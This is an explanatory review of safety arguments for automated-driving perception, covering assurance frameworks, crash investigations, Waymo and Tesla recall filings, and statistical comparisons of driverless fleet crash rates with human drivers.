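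Developers are usually advised to start the safety case when they start the design. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) report from their experience that the automotive industry commonly writes the argument last. Developers may then build it around whatever evidence they happen to have. The researchers, from TU Braunschweig and several partners including the truck group TRATON, want every round of development to begin with a concept for the argument. Developers would refine the argument along with the vehicle and keep revising it while the fleet is on the road.

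In the JAAD exercise, Gauerhof and colleagues wrote the data requirements first, which led them to discover that the videos contained no fog. A team that started from the videos might never have checked for it. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues built a prototype before applying ISO 21448 and AMLAS, and found that this sped up the later safety work. The two approaches are compatible if the team is prepared to throw the prototype away. Loba and colleagues illustrate their process with a single argument, about a vehicle that leaves its operational design domain, so there is no evidence yet that the process leads to safer vehicles.

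Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, changes the form of the argument by requiring authors to look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. They must refute each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk. For SMIRK, a defeater to the claim that the guard is safe would be that it rejects people in unfamiliar clothes. The team would have had to test the claim for each figure, and the argument would have included the road worker's results.

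*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to end-to-end driving systems. The researchers, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, divide the argument into requirements, testing and the time after release. Aiming to make the argument complete, they split each part into development steps and examine every step under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. The headings make it harder to forget a whole topic, but someone still has to think of specific cases within each one, such as a rain cape under "environment".

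Chen and colleagues also criticise AMLAS because its evidence is laborious to produce, it has few tools, and it covers systems that learn while driving in little depth. SMIRK supports the first complaint, as its safety case needed 34 documents even for an empty road. Templates may still spread, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) addresses networks that combine vision, language and driving actions.

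### What Aurora and Waymo have published

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published a safety case framework in 2021. Its top claim is that the company's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle is proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, continuously improving, and resilient to misuse and attacks, and the company is trustworthy. Waymo's 2020 account of its methods instead covers the hardware, the driving behaviour and the operation of the fleet as separate layers.

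Aurora's structure is easier to read as an argument because each branch is a claim that could be false, while Waymo's account gives more detail on the methods that produce the evidence. A pedestrian detector would come mainly under proficiency at Aurora and under driving behaviour at Waymo, but neither document limits how often it may miss a pedestrian or gives test results that would support such a limit. The published frameworks therefore stop at a much more general level than the one where SMIRK begins, and outsiders can't tell how the companies connect the two levels. Commercial secrecy explains part of this, but the companies could still publish the form of such a requirement with the numbers removed, as the Bosch outline did in 2017.

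### The middle is stronger than the ends

The trial cases are strongest in the steps from a written requirement to an independent test. SMIRK's documents link each data requirement to the performance limits it supports, and different people trained and tested the network. The team published its results by figure and distance, so anyone can find the problem with the road worker figure using simple arithmetic, which few commercial safety cases allow.

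The limits above this middle part have no published derivation. SMIRK borrowed one from an example, AMLAS requires them to be supplied from elsewhere, and the companies don't publish theirs. Below the middle part, the argument depends on the test conditions resembling the road. This holds for SMIRK only because it runs in the same simulator that produced its training images. Supporting the same claim for a real car would take fleet data on how often each kind of person and weather occurs, which none of the trials had to collect.

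### What engineers say about the work

Engineers describe difficulties in the same places. The Swedish collaboration that later built SMIRK held a series of workshops with automotive experts on neural networks for perception and published the results in 2019. The experts agreed that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of such networks. The researchers recommended borrowing methods from aerospace, placing safety cages around networks and testing complete systems in simulation. They later tried out their own recommendations in SMIRK, which has a safety cage and was tested in simulation.

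In a 2023 study, researchers in Gothenburg interviewed 19 people at five companies about perception systems for driving. The interviewees found it hard to specify requirements in advance and relied instead on scenarios and descriptions of the operational design domain. They also reported trouble breaking requirements down to components, specifying rare cases, and writing specifications for data and labels. In a related study from the same year, ten practitioners from the automotive and telecommunications industries discussed training data and run-time monitors. The researchers identified 17 challenges, including a lack of guidelines for selecting data and a lack of clear conditions for a monitor to check.

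SMIRK's developers spent considerable time agreeing on what a "false positive" is, because newcomers did not understand how a detected pedestrian could be one. The team recommends training on such terms. A safety manager who mistakes a false detection rate for a rate of phantom braking could accept or reject a detector for the wrong reason.

In *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature on developing and releasing driving functions in rapid cycles and found that several questions remain open before companies can do this safely. Nouri's doctoral thesis (2026) includes an industrial report on the challenges of continuously monitoring, improving and deploying autonomous driving.

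Interviews are good evidence that a difficulty exists and of how it arises in daily work, but poor evidence of how common it is. The 19 interviewees volunteered and work at only five companies, and colleagues tend to share the same problems. If one company in ten had a serious gap in its process, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five had it. Much of this research comes from Sweden, and manufacturers in the United States or China may work differently. Interviews also don't establish how well a detector works, because an engineer who finds it hard to specify training data may still have built a good one, and an engineer who reports no difficulty may have overlooked a case such as a road worker.

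## Crash investigations and recalls

Crash investigations and recall filings describe what went wrong in traffic, sometimes second by second from the car's own logs, whereas trial safety cases run mostly in simulators and interviews record what engineers find difficult. Investigations and filings can also be used to check whether an analysis under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 would have identified the cause beforehand. In some of these failures the network did not report a hazard, while in others it did and the rest of the vehicle responded badly. These two kinds of failure call for different requirements and tests.

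### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a human operator behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before, when the car was about 100 metres away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). Braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in 28 metres. But the software classified her as a vehicle, then "other", then a bicycle, and changed the classification several times. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for pedestrians away from crossings.

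Each time the label changed, the software also ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It treated an "other" object without a history as stationary, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. So although she had been walking steadily towards the car's path for several seconds, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that wasn't crossing.

The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment of detection would have cut the impact speed to roughly 15 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed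 Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

No part had broken and the software behaved as its designers intended, so ISO 26262 would not have covered the hazard. ISO 21448, first published a year after the crash, fits it well, because the specification was incomplete and a person with a bicycle was the triggering condition. A team reviewing its list of object classes would probably have asked about people crossing outside a crosswalk. The lost tracking history is harder to find because it arises between the classifier and the path prediction, and a test on single frames would have shown an object in roughly the right place for five seconds.

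### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to analyse the logs, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car started to pull over instead of staying where it was. A camera on the side of the car still recorded the woman's legs, but the software did not recognise that a person was there. The car dragged her until it detected a problem with the movement of a wheel and came to its final stop. Checks for vehicle faults like this one are the kind of safeguard that ISO 26262 is good at producing.

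Analysts often treat pulling over as a safe state for when something else has gone wrong, so they have little reason to list it as a hazard. An ISO 21448 analysis could have covered a person under the car, but only if someone had considered a fallback manoeuvre that starts right after a collision, when the vehicle's usual view of its surroundings is least reliable. Before the crash, this was probably an unknown hazardous scenario, which ISO 21448 calls Area 3.

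### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a camera-only driver-assistance system, and the driver stays responsible. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a run-time monitor, which is software meant to detect when the cameras' view is no longer good enough and warn the driver. Federal investigators are examining whether it works.

NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024. On 18 March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD's monitor for reduced visibility did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately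 before the impact. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes, and NHTSA found that in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

Tesla estimated that a later version of the monitor might have affected three of the nine cases. That isn't a detection rate, because all nine cases are crashes, which leaves out the occasions when the monitor warned the driver in time. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, requests the figures needed to calculate one, including the monitor's true and false alarms and its correct and missed detections. It also requests the number of training images that show fog, glare or dust. NHTSA asks what Tesla changed to reduce needless braking, and how much those changes increased missed detections. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and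 removed its chime.

The answers were due on 12 August. The investigation was still running in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), and NHTSA plans to analyse six more incidents.

Glare is one of the easiest triggering conditions to predict, and Tesla knew enough about degraded images to build a monitor for them. An ISO 21448 analysis would have identified the problem and shown that relying on cameras alone leaves a single-point insufficiency with only the driver as backup. The claim that the monitor would detect the degradation early enough for the driver to react was unsupported. The monitor probably judges visibility from the same camera images, in which case glare from a low sun can cause both the detector and the monitor to fail.

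### Waymo's recall filings

American manufacturers must file a recall when they find a safety defect, even if a software update has already fixed it, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Waymo's filings are therefore the fullest public record of how a driverless car misjudges where it may drive. The table lists six of these filings.

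| Filing | Vehicles | What the car perceived | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, barriers | 1,212 | Sometimes missed thin objects such as chains and gates | Hit them at low speed, at least seven times |
| December 2025, school buses | 3,067 | A stopped school bus | Slowed or stopped, then drove on too early |
| May 2026, floods | 3,791 | Water that might be impassable | Slowed and drove in |
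| June 2026, freeway work zones | 3,871 | Missed the closure in some cases, possibly not in others | Drove in, sometimes at speed |
| November 2026, closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Did not correctly recognise lanes closed by cones or vehicles | Drove in |
| November 2026, hand signals | 4,488 | An officer's signal to stop, until traffic hid the officer | Stopped, moved off and hit another vehicle |

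Only the barrier recall is a plain failure to detect. In the flood case, an empty car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected potentially impassable water and continued at reduced speed. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that floodwater washed the car off the road.

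A perception test would have scored this as a success, but the car could not tell how deep the water was, so the planner received only a report of a possible hazard. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, and stopping for every wet patch on a fast road would risk rear-end collisions. The company needed a rule for water of unknown depth, which a limit on the perception network's errors could not have provided.

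Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. But in May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to Texas Public Radio.

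NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the defect behind the school-bus recall to a release of 20 August 2025 that changed how Waymo's software predicts other road users' intentions. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, a car that had correctly stopped for a bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The feature for priority vehicles was older and had not caused this behaviour before. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and police or other authorities issued 12 citations before the recall's software update had reached every car.

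This failure fits ISO 26262 better than most others. The rule "stay stopped for a school bus" is easy to write down. A release that breaks an existing rule is a systematic software fault, which change management and regression tests should catch. Retesting only the prediction software wouldn't have been enough, since its new predictions may have been better on average.

In the hand-signal case, the car recognised an officer's signal and stopped. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, gives the filing's account of what followed. Crossing traffic hid the officer, the intersection ahead cleared, and the car moved off without permission and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. The software did not keep following the instruction when it could no longer see the officer. Like the Uber car, it lost information it had already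 perceived, a failure that no test on separate images can reveal.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old who was crossing near a school. According to Waymo's statement in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026), the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB, which is investigating, places the crash in a 25 mph zone about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. A car doing 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped just short of the child, because slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes as much distance as stopping from about 16. Even perfect detection would not determine how fast a car should pass parked vehicles that could hide a child, and neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 gives a figure.

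### Thirteen entries, then eleven more

Freeway work zones are the most troubling of Waymo's cases because the company repaired the problem more than once. The first two rows below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's amended filing of 2 July. The other rows come from the press accounts of the November recall.

| Dates in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes | What Waymo changed |
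|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6, past signs that closed the ramps | Restricted freeway driving until it had operational measures in place |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7, between the cones that closed a lane | Restricted freeway driving; installed new software from 16 to 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Narrowed the conditions for driving on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Added limits on 10 and 11 November, then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere |

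The filing attributes the May entries to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the work zone. The distinction matters for a safety case. If the car failed to recognise the zone, Waymo has to improve the perception network or its training data. If it recognised the cones but steered between them to avoid something else, the planner weighed the two dangers wrongly. The filing doesn't show how many of the seven entries had each cause. The remedy covered both, with better recognition of work zones, a higher priority for them and lower speed wherever the car detects a possible one.

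Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. The next incidents in the filings date from October. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight up to 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to Tiền Phong, cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles had closed the lanes in the first eight incidents, and in the last three the cars drove into a work zone marked by cones. Waymo had narrowed the conditions in which its cars were permitted to drive on 6 November to prevent this. It reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven incidents.

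On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a restriction to Waymo's deployment permit that barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Two incidents led to the order. On 5 November, three cars entered a work zone, and a day later a car tried to pass police vehicles on a San Francisco freeway (Kelety, Associated Press, 2026).

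The police vehicles were conducting a traffic break. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes this as a manoeuvre in which patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back, often so that crews can clear the road ahead. The lanes ahead contain no cones or signs, and a map of drivable road would show them as free. Only the movement of the police cars closes the lanes, so a network that labels each image separately has nothing to label as closed.

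The order stands until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations, but tests with a human driver may continue. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets and on 19 November filed the recall of 4,488 vehicles. On 30 November, Rivers reported that the final remedy was still in development.

### When a repair is the evidence

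Under ISO 21448, a scenario moves from Area 2 (known and hazardous) to Area 1 (known and not hazardous) once engineers have changed the vehicle and retested it. A safety case for a fleet depends heavily on this step. Nobody expects a first release to be free of weaknesses, so the company argues that it finds each one, fixes it and checks the fix. Waymo's handling of closed lanes is a direct test of that argument, and three times in seven months its vehicles entered closed lanes again after a corrective measure.

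The simplest explanation is that Waymo repaired a narrower problem than the one it had. A human driver would recognise ramp signs in Phoenix, cones in the Bay Area and a police car parked across a lane as closures, but they look very different in a camera image. If the new software handles all the recordings from April and May when engineers replay them, that shows it recognises those closures, but the safety case must show that it recognises closures in general. To support that claim, engineers need to test the software on kinds of closure that played no part in the repair, much as SMIRK's test figures exposed weaknesses that the training figures could not.

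The number of successful encounters also has to be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet entered one closed lane for every 1,000 closures it met. By the zero-failure bound, showing with 95% confidence that a repair had cut this rate tenfold would take 30,000 closures without an entry. The bound assumes that the closures are independent trials, which is hard to achieve with a fleet because every car runs the same software. A closure that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next one to arrive, whereas human drivers' mistakes are more independent. The 13 entries in the June filing happened on three days, five of them on one day and seven on another.

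A quiet period proves little about the future rate. If no Waymo car entered a closed lane between 25 June and 30 September, those 98 days would support a rate of at most one entry in 33 days. There were 11 entries in the next 40 days. Something had probably changed, possibly because of more freeway driving, different roadworks, a software release, or the freeway service that began in Austin in September. The bound assumes that conditions stay the same, but they change constantly as a fleet grows.

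An assessor should also treat a failed repair as evidence about the repair process. Suppose she starts out 80% confident that a company is good at repairs, meaning that nine in ten of its remedies hold. If it isn't good at them, she expects only three in ten to hold. One failed remedy lowers her confidence to 36%, a second to about 8% and a third to about 1%. The starting figures are invented, but the direction of the argument doesn't depend on them. Waymo's measures in April were operational and not a new version of the software, so they deserve less weight as evidence. After two or three recurrences, a company's claim that it has fixed the problem and passed its own tests needs much stronger tests behind it than it did the first time.

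Waymo can fairly argue that the cycle worked. Its committee met the day after the entries of 19 April and again the day after those of 18 May. In the spring it limited its cars before any regulator ordered it to, and it reported no injuries from the autumn entries. ISO 21448 requires monitoring after release because some weaknesses only appear then. This is a good defence of the monitoring, but it doesn't support the claim that the repairs generalise, and road workers were at risk while Waymo was finding out. Stopping driverless freeway driving, a functional restriction under Clause 8, was the measure that reliably ended the entries. An assessor can verify such a restriction without any knowledge of the network, so a safety case should rely on restrictions first, and the developer should lift them only as evidence for a repair accumulates.

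NHTSA has also questioned whether the remedies in other recalls worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA opened a query in November into whether the school-bus update had failed, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. Tesla updated about two million cars in December 2023 to prevent misuse of its Autopilot system. Four months later, NHTSA questioned that remedy after finding crashes in cars that already had it. According to Digital Trends, a high completion rate for an update shows that cars received the fix, but not that it worked.

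### Naming the cause beforehand

An ISO 26262 analysis would have identified few of these causes, because none of them is reported as a broken component. The exception is the school-bus case, where a change in one part of the software caused another part to violate a rule it had to follow. The other failures fall under ISO 21448, whose categories cover all of them once the facts are known.

Some of these failures were easier to foresee than others, though hindsight makes all of them look more obvious than they were. Any competent list of conditions for driving in American cities includes roadworks, floods, low sun and police officers directing traffic, so a team could have listed those without seeing a single failure. It would have been harder to think of an officer who disappears behind a passing lorry, or a courtesy rule that makes a car leave a school bus too early. The person under the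 Cruise car was probably the hardest to foresee.

So in most of the cases, the engineers had identified the hazard, but a later step was missing. They knew about work zones, since the software already had a way of dealing with cones, but they had no way to tell whether it handled enough kinds of work zone. ISO 21448 leaves that judgement to the company. The failures to act raise another problem for a safety case built around the network. In the flood and school-bus cases, perception had reported what mattered, but the vehicles were not designed to respond correctly. The ISCaP template assumes that the rest of the vehicle works as designed, so it would have assigned these cases no risk.

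### Missing denominators

Case reports can't show how often an error occurs. The filings count entries into closed lanes but not the closures that the cars avoided, so 11 entries could mean one failure in a hundred closures or one in a hundred thousand. The size of a recall doesn't show the error rate either. The June filing covers all 3,871 vehicles with the affected software, of which at most 13 had entered a closed lane. When Cruise recalled its fleet in November 2023, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A safety case needs this kind of estimate, but this one came from the company's own calculation.

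Incident counts also grow with fleet size. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, accidents involving Waymo cars in the city tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile fell.

Luck partly determines which cases become public. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a media report about one car. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all the relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can learn. In the most recent serious case, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, on 13 October and badly injured two officers in a patrol car. The driver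 said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators have not confirmed that the system was active.

Crash investigators have no record of the crashes that automation prevents. If a car brakes for a child whom a distracted driver would have hit, the event appears at most in the company's log. Reports of failures would therefore look much the same whether a fleet had halved the number of injuries or doubled it.

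## Crash rates of driverless fleets

A recall filing gives the number of failures but not the number of miles driven without failure. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so anyone can calculate its fleet's crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers. The comparison favours Waymo so strongly that some observers consider the safety question settled. If they are right, a good crash record for the whole vehicle could replace most of the argument about how often its perception network misses people.

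### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo reports on its safety data page that its fleet drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the fleet's crashes on surface streets, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts with the exact Poisson method, treating the human rate as known.

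| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |

The interval for serious crashes is wide because only three occurred. Waymo's figures for December 2025, after 170.7 million miles, imply the same total, so the fleet drove about 100 million more miles without another serious crash. Human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance. The count may still rise because Waymo lists a case as unknown until it obtains the police report.

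Waymo's researchers produced most of the studies behind these figures, including peer-reviewed papers on the first 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked the result independently in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study. They read reports of 736 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval from 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to the reduction in Waymo's own analysis.

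Insurance claims show the same pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the driving population. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer, so its advantage doesn't come mainly from having newer cars than average.

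Waymo's weakest result is for rear-end collisions, which make up 88 of its 183 injury crashes and are only 48% less common than for human drivers. Crashes caused by phantom braking would fall in this category. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo car 40% less often than into a human-driven one, but the interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

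The human rates come from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

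Waymo adjusts for location by weighting the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo drives 80% of its miles in the centre, the adjusted human benchmark is 5.2.

Waymo also corrects the human benchmark for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police. The correction raises the benchmark by almost half, and without it the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious crashes or airbag deployments, which if anything favours the human drivers in the comparison.

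The IIHS study provides a check on the weighting because it used human crash rates for whole urban areas. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's injury benchmark is 1.33 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.69 in Los Angeles, compared with IIHS rates of 1.33 and 1.73. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 4.56 and the IIHS rate is 1.27. The years differ slightly, but most of the gap probably comes from the weighting, since Waymo drives a lot in the dense city and the IIHS area includes suburbs. With the IIHS rate, corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be about 64% instead of 90%.

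Neither benchmark accounts for empty cars. In 31 of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted, nobody was in the Waymo car, so fewer people could be hurt. Among crashes above a severity threshold, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found an injury in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones, and attributed about 42% of that gap to empty vehicles. Waymo responds that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag deployments have fallen about as much as injuries.

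The benchmark also describes the average driver, a lower standard than the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. In simulations, Waymo compares its system with an unimpaired, attentive driver. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### Fleets without published mileage

No national rule in the United States requires operators to report their mileage, and IIHS noted in July 2026 that only Waymo provided its driverless miles voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Amazon's Zoox, but could not calculate a rate for either. According to the Los Angeles Times, Zoox and Tesla also claim to be safer than human drivers, but outsiders can't check such claims without the companies' mileage.

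Jang avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. A language model sorted the operators' descriptions into the categories of a federal crash sample. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 23% to 46% of the share among human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 19% to 56%. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the other vehicle 0.12 times as often as it was hit. Without Waymo the ratio was 0.14, with an interval from 0 to 0.45. But a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so these results don't show that any other operator is safe.

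The federal reports are also easy to misread. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for "none" returned 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Operators tow cars that can't resume driving by themselves, even after minor damage, so towing is a poor measure of severity. Operators also write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the coded contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model identified this from the description in only seven.

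The choice of comparison group can reverse a result. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects a New York report that found Waymo had a significantly higher rate of serious and fatal crashes than the city's for-hire drivers. Waymo has avoided comparisons with professional drivers because no public source gives both crashes and miles for these drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

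### The argument from outcomes

People on the road care whether they get hurt, and a crash record measures that directly. It includes every perception error that led to a crash, at its true frequency, along with how the tracker, planner and brakes responded. If low sun blinded the camera and lidar at once, any resulting injuries would be counted. Measuring safety this way does not require a list of hazardous patterns, an assumption that missed frames are independent or a test set that resembles the road, which were the weakest parts of the derivations and trial safety cases.

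Supporters add that human drivers get licences without anyone asking how their visual systems work. Delay also leads to deaths and injuries, since human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over Waymo's miles. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* puts Waymo's serious-injury rate at about one-tenth of the human rate, and the newer figures put it at about one-twentieth. In Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association argues for judging the technology by data from millions of miles instead of "a single viral video".

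This argument uses a criterion called positive risk balance, which Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, define as being safer than a human driver, usually measured by deaths. They recommend also comparing injuries of each severity and checking whether some road users, such as pedestrians, bear more of the risk than before. The comparison should be with human drivers under the same conditions, as Waymo tries to do with its benchmark.

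### Deaths, updates and unfamiliar roads

Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, says we don't know. That is too sceptical for injuries on the streets where Waymo has driven most, given that IIHS and Waymo agree, but he has a point about deaths. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or six over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo had three serious crashes, a count that includes any fatal ones. If all three were fatal, the confidence interval would run from 0.6 to 8.8, which includes six. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles.

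The record also combines every software version since driverless service began. According to the June update from Waymo (2026), the fleet had passed 220 million miles by the end of March, so it now drives about 17 million miles a month. At its average crash rate, it has about 11 injury crashes a month, give or take three. An error in a new release that injured someone once every 5 million miles would add about three crashes a month, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Over a year, the same error would cause about 40. Waymo learned of its school-bus error from monitoring, and the error had not been apparent in its crash rate.

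The comparison is also a limited guide to safety on new roads. It covers only five of the 15 metropolitan areas where, according to Potter, Waymo runs driverless rides, and none of the five gets much snow. It also excludes freeways, so the 2026 entries into closed freeway lanes did not change the figures. The autumn entries caused no collisions that could have counted even if freeways had been included.

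The percentage reduction is also a poor predictor of the reduction in a new city. Across the five areas, Waymo's rate varies only between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, while the human benchmark varies between 1.95 and 6.71. The reduction therefore depends mostly on how often human drivers crash in each city. If they had one injury crash per million miles, a Waymo rate of 0.86 would be a reduction of only 14%.

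### Releasing a car before it has a record

A fleet record can't justify the first release, because it doesn't exist yet. Koopman and Wagner describe a circular problem in which only large-scale driving can remove the uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty makes large-scale driving hard to justify. They imagine a developer with 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recordings, and 10 million miles of road tests. The recordings would still miss some events that are individually rare but may together be common, like the many unusual kinds of pedestrian in the earlier testing example.

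The positive trust balance approach lets a company deploy when it has good reason to expect acceptable safety, even if it can't yet prove it. In return, the company must follow engineering standards rigorously, track safety performance indicators, investigate near misses as well as crashes, and have a strong safety culture. It must not plan to release a weak first version and fix it with updates. This realistically describes how driverless cars reach the road, but a company's safety culture is harder for an assessor to measure than its crash rate.

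Staged release limits the harm from a mistake. Waymo drove 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 0.39 serious crashes per million miles, so a car ten times as dangerous would probably have caused none in 2022 (0.27 expected). But so few miles provide little evidence of safety. By the zero-failure bound, showing that a car matches the human rate takes about 450,000 miles without an injury crash, or 7.7 million without a serious one.

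Simulated replay can provide evidence earlier than fleet crash rates can. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The first result is weaker evidence of driving skill, because obeying the speed limit and staying sober would prevent many of these crashes. Replay also leaves out crashes that only an automated car would cause, such as dragging a pedestrian while pulling over.

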